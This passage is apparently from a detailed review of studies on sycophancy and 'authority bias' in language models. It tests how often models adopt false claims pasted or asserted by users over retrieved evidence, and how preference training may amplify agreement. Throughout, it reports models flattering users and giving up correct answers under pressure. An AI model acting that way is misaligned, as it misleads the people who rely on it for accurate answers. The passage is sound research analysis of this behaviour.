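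The order of the passages had little effect on how often the models were right overall. Vicuna's error rate, averaged over false user passages and false retrieved passages, was 21.3% in one order and 19.4% in the other, and the other models' rates changed less. Order mostly affected which source's errors the models repeated.

### What else may have moved

Another problem with the order experiment is that Li and colleagues print the standard prompt but not the reordered one, so it is unclear where the question appeared in the second version. In the standard prompt, the block labelled QUERY contains the user's passage followed by the question, which ends the prompt. They describe rearranging the "user input questions" and the retrieved texts, which suggests that the whole QUERY block, including the question, moved to the front.

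If so, the model read the user's passage, then the question, then the retrieved passage, and the user's text came immediately before the question in both versions. S would then include any advantage from that position, as well as the effect of the request to read the user's paragraphs, which presumably moved with them. The change in the gap would reflect both the new order of the passages and the earlier position of the question.

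If the question had stayed at the end, the retrieved passage would have been next to it in the second version. Averaging the two gaps would then cancel any advantage of being next to the question, and S would be a cleaner measure of the source's effect. Li, Chu and colleagues used this arrangement in their 2026 study of user and document assertions, presenting the two assertions in both orders and always placing the question after them.

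Results conflict on which position helps. In a later study, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave models a web document supporting each answer to a contested yes-or-no question, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Models kept their original answer more often when the document supporting it came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of keeping it was 3.5% higher than in the reverse order. Li and colleagues' table shows the opposite pattern, with the later passage gaining in all six models.

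The position of the question in the two prompts might explain this. Naphade's standard template puts the question before the documents, next to the first one, whereas Li and colleagues' standard prompt puts it after the passages, next to the last one. Perhaps models give extra weight to whatever is closest to the question, though neither experiment tested this. Naphade's experiment also differed in that its documents carried no sources and many of its questions were matters of public debate.

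*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), on the other hand, found that when one piece of evidence was more recent than the other, models generally did better if the more recent one came later in the prompt. Gemma models were accurate in either order, while order affected some Qwen3 models more. Gemma was also among the models least affected by order in Li and colleagues' experiment, although the two studies probably used different versions. The size of an order effect, and maybe its direction, seems to depend on the model and the prompt, so a test of authority bias needs to try both orders with each model.

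### Plausible replacements and numerical answers

Li and colleagues also compared the three kinds of replacement in ABDD, and their chart shows more wrong answers and a stronger bias for corpus replacements than for aliases or typeswaps. They attribute this to corpus replacements being of the same type as the original answer, which makes them fit the passage. A typeswap is often obviously wrong, as when the answer to a question about how a young boy travelled is "Saturday". A model can reject that without knowing anything about the boy, but neither the grammar nor the general sense of the sentence rules out another means of transport.

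They explain the lower figures for aliases in a similar way. Many aliases are rare or awkward in context, like "IV" for "4", and they argue that this makes the wrong answer easier to detect. But an alias isn't wrong, so a model that answers "4" may have produced the more common form. The typeswap comparison is better evidence for their explanation because the typeswap answers are false.

The type of answer also mattered. Within the corpus set, error rates and authority bias were higher when the answer was a number and lower when it was a place or organisation. Li and colleagues again report these results only in a chart. They argue that numbers have weaker links to the surrounding text, so a paragraph about a school reads just as well with 650 pupils as with 400. Places usually have more connections to the rest of a passage. In the paper's example, "New York" replaces "Egypt" in a text that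 still mentions deserts and pyramids, which a model can easily tell don't belong in New York.

That example also involves parametric knowledge, because the passage may never state that pyramids are in Egypt, and the model would then have to know it from training. The model may also remember the answers to questions about places and organisations better than it remembers exact figures. If so, Wu, Wu and Zou's ClashEval results suggest that it would accept false answers to those questions less readily, since models in that study accepted a wrong document more readily when they had given their own answer a low probability. The two explanations are hard to separate with Wikipedia questions, because familiarity with a subject helps a model both to recall the answer and to notice that a false one doesn't fit.

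The bias gap may also be larger for numbers for a simpler reason. The gap tends to grow when both error rates do, even if the models' relative preference for the user stays the same. This is hard to check from a chart without printed values, but it can be checked for the three kinds of replacement using the Llama 3 results.

### Llama 3 across the three sets

Li and colleagues added Llama 3 8B to see whether the bias would persist in a more capable model, and tested it on 1,000 pairs from each of the three sets. The corpus gap, at 15.4 points, was by far the largest.

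| Replacement | Errors with a false retrieved passage | Errors with a false user passage | Bias gap | User rate divided by retrieved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | 4.2% | 12.8% | 8.6 points | 3.0 |
| Corpus | 6.1% | 21.5% | 15.4 points | 3.5 |
| Typeswap | 2.1% | 6.5% | 4.4 points | 3.1 |

Li and colleagues attribute the low typeswap gap to Llama 3's better reasoning, which lets it discard clearly wrong passages. They take the corpus gap as evidence that the model still struggles with plausible falsehoods.

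The gap between the two error rates is three and a half times as large for corpus replacements as for typeswaps, but their ratio, shown in the last column of the table, hardly changes. For both kinds of replacement, Llama 3 was between 3 and 3.5 times as likely to make an error when the altered passage came from the user.

A simple model of how Llama 3 chooses between passages fits these figures well. Suppose that in most conflicts it identifies the true passage and answers correctly, whoever supplied it. In the remaining, unresolved conflicts, it follows the user's passage with a fixed probability and the retrieved passage otherwise. The error rate when the user's passage is false is then the share of unresolved conflicts multiplied by the probability of following the user's passage. The error rate when the retrieved passage is false is the same share multiplied by the probability of following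 the retrieved passage. Because these two probabilities sum to one, the two error rates add up to the share of unresolved conflicts.

In the corpus set, 27.6% of conflicts were unresolved (21.5% plus 6.1%). Llama 3 would have picked the user's text in 78% of these (21.5 out of 27.6). The same calculation gives 75% for aliases, where 17% of conflicts were unresolved, and 76% for typeswaps, where 8.6% were. With 1,000 pairs per set, such small differences in the preference for the user could easily be due to chance.

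On this reading, same-type replacements produce more authority bias, as measured by the gap, because Llama 3 fails to resolve more of the conflicts and has to guess more often. They don't seem to make it much more likely to favour the user's text when it guesses. However, the calculation treats each conflict as either resolved or not, while a real model may weigh the content and the source together.

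For the six older models in the standard order, the calculation puts the preference for the user in unresolved conflicts at 68% for ChatGPT-3.5, about 70% for Gemma and Llama 2 13B, 75% for Llama 2 7B, 77% for Vicuna and 89% for Mistral. Mistral stands out much more on this measure than on the gap because it left relatively few conflicts unresolved but nearly always sided with the user in them. When the user's text came first, Vicuna showed almost no preference, at 52%, and Mistral's figure fell to 79%.

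The figures support Li and colleagues' suggestion that the bias depends heavily on how easily a model can identify the altered passage, but give less support to the idea that newer models will be less biased. Llama 2 7B had a gap of 16.2 points in the standard order, against 15.4 for Llama 3 8B on the corpus set. If the two experiments used similar questions, the newer model of roughly the same size reduced the gap by less than a point. Size may have mattered more, since Llama 2 13B had a gap of 8.9 points, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a trend.

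### No replication on later models

No replication of ABDD on later models appears to have been published by October 2026. Llama 3 8B is the newest model with ABDD results, and the team that built the dataset produced them. Li and colleagues also left Llama 3 out of the order experiment, so its 15.4-point gap may include a position effect as large as Vicuna's or as small as Gemma's.

The closest later test, by Li, Chu and colleagues, included Llama 3 8B. It used single sentences such as "The answer is bank, I assume" for the user and "The answer is bank, documents say" for the document, as well as longer versions that repeated the details of the question. The researchers divided the user's influence on the odds of a correct answer by the document's influence, so a value above 1 means that the user had more influence. For the version of Llama 3 8B that Meta had trained to follow instructions,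 the value was 1.09 on common-sense questions and 0.65 on school mathematics problems. The version without that training favoured the user on both, with values of 1.28 and 1.20.

These numbers make it unlikely that Llama 3 8B has a fixed preference for user-supplied text that would show up in every task. They don't contradict the ABDD result, because an "I assume" is much weaker evidence than a full paragraph.

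## How newer models weigh a user's claim against evidence

Later experiments have mostly presented models with evidence that conflicts with a user's claim, without a passage from the user to support that claim. A model that accepts such a claim over the evidence makes a clearer mistake than the models in Li and colleagues' test did. But a model that keeps to the evidence when a user simply disagrees could still favour a false paragraph that the user pasted in.

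### Climate claims under pressure

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models on 770 claims from two US National Climate Assessments. The experts who wrote the assessments had rated their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low, and the models had to choose the same rating. The models had between 0.27 and 32 billion parameters, and most came out in 2024 or early 2025. They are newer than most of the models in Li and colleagues' test but well behind the best models of late 2026.

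The researchers gave each model one of four levels of evidence, each of which added a section from the assessment to the one before:

1. The claim alone.
2. A description of the evidence for it, such as studies and observations.
3. The main uncertainties and research gaps.
4. The experts' account of their confidence, with their reasons.

They combined each level with a neutral prompt and with three kinds of user pressure, for 16 conditions in total. In the first kind, the user stated a belief about the rating. In the second, the user objected that the rating seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure, although each test was a single message, so the model had not yet given a rating. In the third, an appeal to authority, the user reported that several researchers considered the evidence limited. The authority here is the researchers', so this condition tests the effect of secondhand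 expert opinion more than that of the user's own standing.

The user argued for "low" whenever the experts had rated a claim high or very high, and for "very high" whenever they had rated it medium or low. A model that always followed the user would therefore score zero.

### From the bare claim to the full account

The table gives the percentage of correct ratings under the appeal to authority.

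| Evidence in the prompt | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 4.3 | 7.4 | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| With the description of the evidence | 38.1 | 26.6 | 24.0 | 16.6 |
| With research gaps as well | 35.8 | 29.2 | 19.4 | 11.7 |
| With the account of confidence as well | 58.6 | 56.5 | 49.6 | 47.3 |

With the claim alone and a neutral prompt, Mistral 7B chose the right rating 52.9% of the time. The appeal to authority cut this to 4.3%. The description of the evidence restored most of the lost accuracy, the research gaps made little difference, and the account of confidence raised accuracy above the original 52.9%.

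Gemma 3 12B began with much higher accuracy under pressure but got worse as Koneru and colleagues added evidence, falling from 26.9% with the claim alone to 11.7% with the description and the gaps. It recovered only when the prompt included the account of confidence. The description and the gaps each also made its errors more serious, as measured by the ranked probability score, which penalises a wrong rating by its distance from the right one. If the right rating is "very high", a model that puts all its probability on "high" gets a penalty of 1, and one that puts it all on "low" gets a penalty of 3.

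Research gaps could have this effect because they resemble the user's argument. The user claims that the evidence is limited, and the prompt then lists its actual limits, as described by experts. The instructions also defined the lower ratings by features such as few sources and inconsistent findings, so a list of gaps can seem to support a rating of "low". The account of confidence explains how the experts weighed those gaps against the evidence and what they concluded. Without it, the model has to weigh them itself while the user presses for one answer. Koneru and colleagues similarly suggest that uncertainty on its own leaves more room for an interpretation that suits the user.

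This explanation covers only part of the decline. Gemma lost 10.3 points when the researchers added the description of the evidence, and another 4.9 when they then added the research gaps. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two losses were 4.3 and 4.6 points. The description may itself contain caveats, or a longer prompt may make the task harder. A control with irrelevant text of the same length would have helped to separate these possibilities.

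Separating the results by expert rating would also test the explanation. When the experts rated a claim medium or low, the user argued that confidence should be very high, so the research gaps should have helped the model resist. Koneru and colleagues don't report results for these claims separately. Because these claims make up only about 24% of the total, the overall figures mostly reflect users who argued that the evidence was weak.

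A model that always answered "high" would score 53.9%, because the experts gave that rating to 415 of the 770 claims. Mistral's neutral score of 52.9% is therefore not evidence that it knew much about climate science, although its fall to 4.3% under pressure clearly shows the effect of that pressure. Its score of 58.6% with the full text is also unimpressive, because the experts' account normally includes the rating. However, some accounts may contain several ratings, since a language model had split longer messages into separate claims.

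### An instruction inside the pressure

All three pressure messages end with "Please rate it accordingly", so the user is both stating a view and instructing the model to give the rating they prefer. The experiment can't distinguish a model that treats the user's claim as evidence from one that is following the instruction. A person who received the same message from a manager might also write "low" without changing their mind about the science.

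In the neutral prompts with evidence, the researchers told the model to rate the claim "Based ONLY on the provided context". They don't make clear whether they kept this instruction when they added pressure. If they did, the model had conflicting instructions. If they didn't, the neutral and pressured conditions differed in more than the user's opinion, and the missing instruction could explain part of the fall in accuracy.

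Comparisons among the three kinds of pressure are safer, since all three contain the same request. No single kind has the largest effect on every model. With the claim alone, the appeal to authority lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score only slightly, from 31.8% to 28.3%, but the sceptical question lowered it to 14.7%.

### The uneven effect of size

Larger models did not always resist pressure better. With the claim alone, the smallest Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters) scored 54.2% under both the neutral prompt and the appeal to authority. Under the appeal, the 1-billion and 4-billion versions scored 0.0%, and the 12-billion version scored 26.9%. In the Qwen 2.5 family, scores under the appeal were 0.0% at 0.5 billion parameters, 7.4% at 7 billion and 36% at 32 billion.

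The smallest Gemma is probably not as strong as its score of 54.2% suggests, since it would get almost exactly that score by answering "high" every time. If it did that, neither the user's claim nor the evidence would affect its answer. Without this model, the scores above never fall as model size increases in either family. But Koneru and colleagues also found an uneven pattern when the models had the full text, so the smallest model may not explain all of the unevenness.

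Model family mattered as well as size. Microsoft's Phi-4, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 44.3% when the appeal included only the claim, ahead of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama 3.1 8B did far better than Mistral 7B, which is nearly the same size. Differences in training probably explain much of this, but the study did not vary training independently of other factors.

The models also differed in how certain they were of their answers. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each of the four ratings and calculated how widely these probabilities were spread along the scale. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the spread was between 0.073 and 0.092 across conditions, roughly what results when a model puts at least 90% of its probability on one rating and the rest on the next. The model was therefore nearly certain of its answers under the appeal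 to authority, even though almost all of them were wrong. Mistral's spread was about six times as large, so a system that checked these probabilities would have been more likely to detect its uncertainty.

### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues removed the instruction to comply and tested much newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and had an older model choose the most plausible wrong answer to each. For each tested model, they kept the questions it had answered correctly, added one sentence in favour of the wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to it.

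The test versions differ only in the source of the wrong answer. In one, the user believes it, and in another, a friend of the user does. Others attribute it to a professor, a standard textbook or two independent experts who agree. In the last version, the model calls a lookup tool that returns the wrong answer.

All the sources changed some answers. The credible ones changed far more than the user's own belief did, and the user's belief had more influence than the friend's. The paper gives these results in charts, so the ranking is clearer than the exact sizes of the effects. The ranking was much the same when the model had already answered and the claim came in a second message beginning "Are you sure?"

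The comparison between the user's claim and the friend's is the closest of these to a test of authority bias, because neither claim has any support. It's still an imperfect test, because a user who writes "I believe the answer is C" endorses C, while a user who passes on a friend's answer doesn't say whether they agree, and probably would if they did. A model could therefore give the friend's answer less weight without favouring claims just because they come from the user.

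Shapira and colleagues also described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose. Some of that influence is reasonable. Suppose that a question has ten options, and that a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested answer 5%. The odds are then 18 to 1 against the suggestion. If the source's mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong options, its support for an answer multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by

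accuracy ÷ ((1 − accuracy) ÷ 9)

| Stated accuracy | Odds multiplied by | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 | 8 to 1 against the suggestion |
| 50% | 9 | 2 to 1 against the suggestion |
| 90% | 81 | 4.5 to 1 for the suggestion |

On these assumptions, the model should switch for the source that is right 90% of the time and keep its answer in the other two cases. The calculation overstates the weight the source deserves, because the suggested answer was the most plausible wrong one and real mistakes would cluster there. If half of the 90% source's mistakes fell on that option, the multiplier would be only 18 and the odds would be even. Switching for a reliable source is therefore sometimes justified, even though that source was always wrong in the experiment. An unsupported "I believe" gives much less reason to switch.

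The tool test most resembles retrieval because the answer reaches the model through a separate channel. Tool results were among the most influential sources, but most models followed an answer nearly as often when the user only reported that the tool had returned it. The models responded mainly to the kind of evidence in the claim, and much less to the channel it came through. This weakens the idea that newer models give special weight to anything in the user's message, but it also means that a tool result invented by the user can influence them nearly as much as a real one.

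### When the user and the source disagree

In those tests, only one source made a claim. Shapira and colleagues also wrote prompts in which the user and another source supported different wrong answers. A typical prompt contains the question, a sentence giving a university professor's answer, and a sentence giving the answer the user believes. They swapped the two answers between the user and the source and varied the order of the sentences, so that neither side benefited overall from a more tempting answer or a better position in the prompt.

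When models abandoned their correct answer, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. This rules out a strong form of authority bias in these four models, in which they would accept the user's claim regardless of the evidence against it.

The comparison leaves out the cases in which a model kept its correct answer. Suppose one model resists both claims in 90 of 100 prompts, follows the source in eight and the user in two. Suppose another resists both in 20, follows the source in 50 and the user in 30. The source accounts for 80% of the changed answers in the first model and about 63% in the second, but the user misleads the second model 15 times as often. In a related experiment with real models, when the user endorsed an answer, Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Opus 5 did so 21% of the time.

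The test also differs from Li and colleagues' in ways that probably make models more likely to favour the source. The source's claim was a single sentence with a label such as "university professor", while the retrieved passages in the earlier test had no such label, and text in a real database often has none either. The user's claim was one unsupported sentence instead of a paragraph. Both claims were wrong, so the test could not measure a bias gap, which requires one of them to be true.

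The professor's answer also reached the model in the user's own message, so a model could side with the professor without preferring text from outside the conversation. Only the tool condition used a separate channel, and the user made no competing claim in that test.

Li, Chu and colleagues used plainer labels when they compared user and document assertions. Across 27 models and two sets of questions, the document had more influence than the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4o, the user's influence was 75% of the document's on common-sense questions and 46% on school mathematics. These ratios cover only correct assertions, so they don't directly measure the damage from false ones. Documents also had more influence in a separate test of false assertions. Models that had answered correctly unaided kept their answer about 41% of the time when the false assertion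 came from the user and about 31% of the time when it came from a document.

The preference for documents nearly disappeared when the assertions became more detailed. The user's average influence was about 85% of the document's on both sets of questions when the assertions were short statements of the answer, and rose to 97% on one set and 99% on the other when they were longer. Both the user's and the document's assertions changed, so this doesn't show what happens when only one is detailed. It suggests that tests with one-line claims may be a poor guide to how models treat a user who supplies a full paragraph.

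The wording of a single sentence can affect whether a model accepts a user's claim. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested several kinds of pressure on questions that involve images. In a single message, GPT-5.4 Mini gave way 79% of the time to a plain statement, 51% to an appeal to authority, 30% to a statement of belief and 18% to an expression of conviction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave way in the same order, although Gemini did so much less often. "I believe" may mark a claim as an opinion, while a plain statement presents it as a fact. A pasted encyclopaedia paragraph consists almost entirely of plain statements, so tests that use only statements of belief could underestimate its influence. The order was less stable over several messages, where Sonnet 4.6 gave way to expressions of conviction 42% of the time, compared with 14% in a single message.

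### An insistent user against passages with the answer

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested a user's claim against actual passages. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Four open models first answered the questions without documents. For each model, the researchers kept the questions it got wrong, presented its wrong answer as a claim in the conversation, and gave it up to 3,000 words of passages that contained the right answer.

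In one version of the prompt, the model appeared to have given the wrong answer itself, in the form "The answer is [answer]." In another, the user stated the wrong answer with certainty and added "Please confirm it." Both versions, and a third with no claim, used the same passages in the same order. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell in each version and how often the model gave the user's answer.

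| Model | Change when the model had seemed to give the answer | Change when the user insisted | Gave the insistent user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 | −2.4 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.0 | −3.5 | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss 120B | −2.0 | −12.6 | 4.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −16.1 | −32.9 | 49.1% |

Gemma and Qwen answered almost entirely from the passages. This is a fairly strong result because the user's false claim was an answer the models had already given on their own, so it matched their parametric knowledge and only the passages contradicted it. In Li and colleagues' test, parametric knowledge would more often have helped the model reject the false passage.

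Nemotron, an Nvidia model, behaved very differently from the other three models. Its accuracy fell from 73.2% when the user made no claim to 40.3% when the user insisted on a false one, and it gave the user's false answer in nearly half of all cases. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3.5 is only slightly larger. Nemotron also almost never declined to answer. When the passages were on the right topic but did not contain the answer, it gave the insistent user's answer 92.5% of the time, compared with 18% to 24% for the others.

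OpenAI's gpt-oss lost accuracy more often by declining to answer than by agreeing with the user. Of the 468 questions it answered correctly when there was no claim, it declined to answer 34 once the user insisted, and gave the user's answer to 19. A fall in accuracy under pressure therefore doesn't always mean that the model agreed with the user. The request to confirm may have caused some of the refusals, since a model that can't confirm a claim may report that it can't determine the answer. Pagadala and colleagues point out that they changed the speaker, the wording and the request together, so the difference between the two versions can't be attributed to the user alone.

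The researchers came closer to separating these in a further experiment with Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, in which the models searched the documents themselves and the wrong answer appeared as a hesitant guess. The models gave that answer 20.3% of the time when the user wrote "My own guess is", and 14.7% of the time when the model seemed to have offered it as its "best guess without searching". But when the researchers put the model's sentence word for word into the user's message, the average difference between user and model disappeared. Qwen still followed the user seven points more often, while Nemotron followed the user seven points less often. With 100 questions per model, the true average difference could plausibly be up to six points in either direction. Some of the user's apparent advantage may have come from the phrase "without searching", which makes a guess sound weaker.

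### Claims that affect the search

A model that does its own searching may repeat a false answer from the conversation because it never reads the page that contradicts that answer. In one set of 100 questions, Qwen3.5 repeated the false answer ten times. The right page appeared in its search results in eight of those cases, but it opened the page in only three. Nemotron repeated the false answer 21 times, and its searches did not find the right page in any of those cases. In most of these cases, the model had not read the evidence, so it was not weighing the claim against it.

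Accuracy also changed less than the number of repeated claims would suggest. With a wrong guess in the conversation, the share of Nemotron's answers that matched the guess rose from 3% to 21%, but its accuracy also rose, from 13% to 19%. The questions were so hard that the guess mostly replaced other wrong answers. A system can therefore become much more likely to repeat a user's mistake without becoming less accurate overall.

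Commercial chatbots have a similar problem when the user's question contains a mistake. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with live web search about recent BBC reports. The chatbots included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4 and two versions of Gemini 3. Chatbots that answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% correctly when the researchers altered a detail in the question, as a user might by misremembering it. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

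Suzgun and colleagues relate this to sycophancy, but part of it may happen because the chatbots fail to find the right article. A false detail can end up in the search query and lead to the wrong pages, and search failures accounted for over 70% of the errors on ordinary questions. The chatbot that detected the most false details, 80% of them, ranked second in accuracy. The most accurate one detected 59% but was better at finding the right article.

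## Why models follow the user's text

An explanation of authority bias has to cover both why models accept false passages at all and why they accept them more often when the user supplies them. Some explanations cover only one of these. Existing research suggests five explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model treats the human user as an authority | A passage gains influence when the prompt attributes it to a human |
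| The model obeys the user's request to read the passage | The advantage passes to the retrieved text if the request covers that text instead |
| The model favours text near the question | The advantage moves with the question |
| Training on human preferences rewards agreement with the user | The bias grows during that training |
| The model updates on any claim in the prompt and gives the user's too much weight | False text from any source misleads the model, and models that resist users also resist documents |

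More than one of these explanations could be true. Preference training might create a tendency to follow the user's text, which the request to read and the position of the question might then trigger.

### The user as a human authority

Li and colleagues favour the explanation that models trust the user too much because the user is human, but the bias gap alone isn't enough to confirm this. A better test would compare how models treat text from the user, from other humans and from a machine.

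The comparison of sources by Shapira and colleagues comes close to testing whether models trust people because they are people. The lookup tool had more influence than the user, and the user's friend had less. If models trusted people for being people, the friend should have had as much influence as the user, and the tool should have had less.

A narrower explanation is that models defer to the user because they work for the user. This fits the finding that the user had more influence than the friend, but it fits less well with the direct conflicts in the same study, where models that changed their answer sided with the more credible source more often than with the user. A model could learn to do what users ask without learning to believe them, just as an employee may follow a manager's instructions without believing that the manager knows more chemistry than a textbook.

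Those tests used 2026 models and one-sentence claims, so trust in humans might still explain how models from 2023 and 2024 treated full paragraphs. Changing the ABDD prompt to describe the QUERY block as the output of another program, rather than as the user's input, would test this. If trust in humans is the cause, the gap should be much smaller with the changed prompt.

### The request to read and the position of the question

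The ABDD prompt includes an instruction to read the user's paragraphs but none to read the retrieved text. Training to follow instructions could therefore lead a model to answer from the user's passage, whether or not it treats the user as reliable. If this is the cause, the gap measures instruction-following more than trust in the user.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. When Pagadala and colleagues put the same sentence in the user's message and in the model's own, the average difference in influence between the two speakers disappeared, which suggests that wording can matter more than the speaker. However, in tests by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, explicit instructions to use a text helped the Qwen models but hindered the Llama models on one set of questions. All seven models in Li and colleagues' tests favoured the user, so a polite request to read could explain that result only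 if its effect were more consistent than that of these explicit instructions.

The user's passage was also next to the question in the standard prompt, and probably in the reordered one. The source effect of 14.15 percentage points for Llama 2 7B in the order experiment could therefore come entirely from any one of three things: the user label, the request to read, or the passage's closeness to the question.

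### How preference training could produce agreement

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to be a useful assistant, a stage called post-training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the model may learn to agree.

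In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading assistants of the time across four writing tasks. In existing records of human preferences, they also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer when it matched the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities of the answers. This shows that the training data favoured agreement with users, but it doesn't show how much that affected the finished models.

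Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight preference in the data can become a strong tendency in the model. The process has two steps. In the first, developers train a reward model, a separate program that gives each answer a score. In the most common version, the scores of answers A and B have to satisfy

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

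If people prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one 60% of the time, the agreeing answer will score about 0.41 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40.

In the second step, developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores without departing too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(β × score)

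where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If every agreeing answer scores 0.41 more than every correcting one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 when β is 1 and by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, when β is 5. A model that originally agreed with a false belief 20% of the time would then agree 27% of the time at the lower pressure and 65% at the higher. The people who compared the answers had only a 60% preference for agreement, but the model has turned it into a much stronger habit.

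The model's original confidence matters too. If it agreed with the false belief just 1% of the time before training, the same high pressure would raise this to 7%. Preference training should therefore increase agreement most on questions where the model was already unsure. This is consistent with ClashEval, in which models accepted wrong documents more readily when their own answers had a low probability, although that study didn't compare models before and after training.

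Real scores vary from answer to answer, so a majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee that training will increase agreement. Suppose people compare ten pairs of answers. In nine, they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and in the tenth, where agreement would be absurd, they choose it only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins about 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds, which determines the average difference in score, is slightly negative because the tenth pair's log-odds are so far below zero. Light training would then reduce agreement. The effect of strong training is harder to predict, since a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can dominate the result.

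Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest two reasons why people might prefer agreement. An agreeing answer can feel more supportive, even to someone who doesn't share the user's belief. People comparing answers may also share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct. If the second reason matters, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. They offer this as a conjecture and didn't test it.

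### What reward models favour in practice

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a false belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 128 answers to each prompt, instructing the model to support the belief in half of them and correct it in the other half. Publicly available reward models then scored all the answers.

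Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, so the reward models favoured correction for the majority. This is much less one-sided than the usual claim that preference training rewards flattery, but it is still a poor result for factual questions, where the correction was always the better answer.

The researchers also tested whether the reward model's scores predicted behaviour. They had a model write several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and increased the number of answers. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. A model that had gone through full preference training also agreed with false beliefs more often than its counterpart without it.

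This is good evidence that preference training can increase agreement with a user's stated belief. It is weaker evidence about authority bias, because the prompts contained no retrieved passage and the user stated a belief instead of supplying a paragraph of evidence. Preference training would explain the ABDD results only if people also preferred answers that match the user's paragraph over answers that match an equally good paragraph from a database, which the study didn't measure.

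### The user against documents and against the model

The type of training appears to affect how strongly models favour what the user says. *User-assistant bias in LLMs* (Pan et al., 2026) tested whether models rely more on the user's earlier statements or their own when the two conflict. Most models trained to follow instructions favoured the user, while models trained to reason through a problem before answering were closer to neutral. In controlled experiments, preference training increased the weight models gave to the user's statements, and reasoning training reduced it.

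This result fits the prediction that preference training strengthens the user's influence, but it came from setting the user against the model's own earlier statement rather than a document. Li, Chu and colleagues compared users with documents and found nearly the opposite. Most models preferred documents, and post-training strengthened that preference. Llama 3 8B also shifted towards documents.

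Both findings can be true. Post-training might teach a model to rely less on its own earlier words and more on outside information, with documents gaining more influence than users. In that case, preference training can't easily explain why a model would favour the user over a document. Post-training also combines several methods, so preference training might increase the user's influence while another method increases the influence of documents even more.

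Instruction training could produce authority bias without any preference for agreement. People often paste in a text and ask a model to summarise it, translate it or answer questions about it, and a good answer follows the text. A model trained on many such examples could learn to treat pasted text as the material to work from. It might still do so when the user wants the truth and the pasted text is wrong. None of these studies tested this explanation, but it would account for a preference for a user's paragraph better than a reward for agreeing with opinions does.

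### Whether the audience changes the answer

If a model agrees with users to win their approval, it should agree less when the user can't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this with the same four models and multiple-choice questions that they used to compare sources. The prompt told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would ever see it. Both versions told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness.

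The user's false belief had about the same effect in both versions. To check whether the models had ignored the information about who would see the answer, the researchers asked them who would receive the response. They also gave the models a choice between an option that earned 0.8 points if the user saw the response and nothing otherwise, and one that always earned 0.4 points, so the better choice depended on the audience. The results indicated that the models could identify the audience and act on that information.

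The result is evidence against deliberate flattery, in which a model has the right answer but gives the user's answer to please them. Preference training could still be the origin of the behaviour, because a model that people rewarded for agreeing might learn to agree automatically, even when there is no one to please.

Telling the model in both versions that only correctness counted may also have reduced any approval-seeking before the comparison began. A third version telling the model that the user's approval determined its score would have shown whether the method could detect approval-seeking at all.

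### Updating on any claim

Shapira and colleagues propose instead that deference to users is part of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answer in response to information in the prompt. A model needs the same process to correct an outdated fact using a retrieved document. On this view, the process goes wrong when the model gives a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves.

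If this is right, models that defer less to users should also defer less to other sources. The researchers measured how often each model adopted an answer endorsed by the user, and how often it adopted one endorsed by a trustworthy source, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool. The suggested answer would have replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one in half of the questions, and corrected a wrong first answer in the other half.

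| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the trustworthy source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

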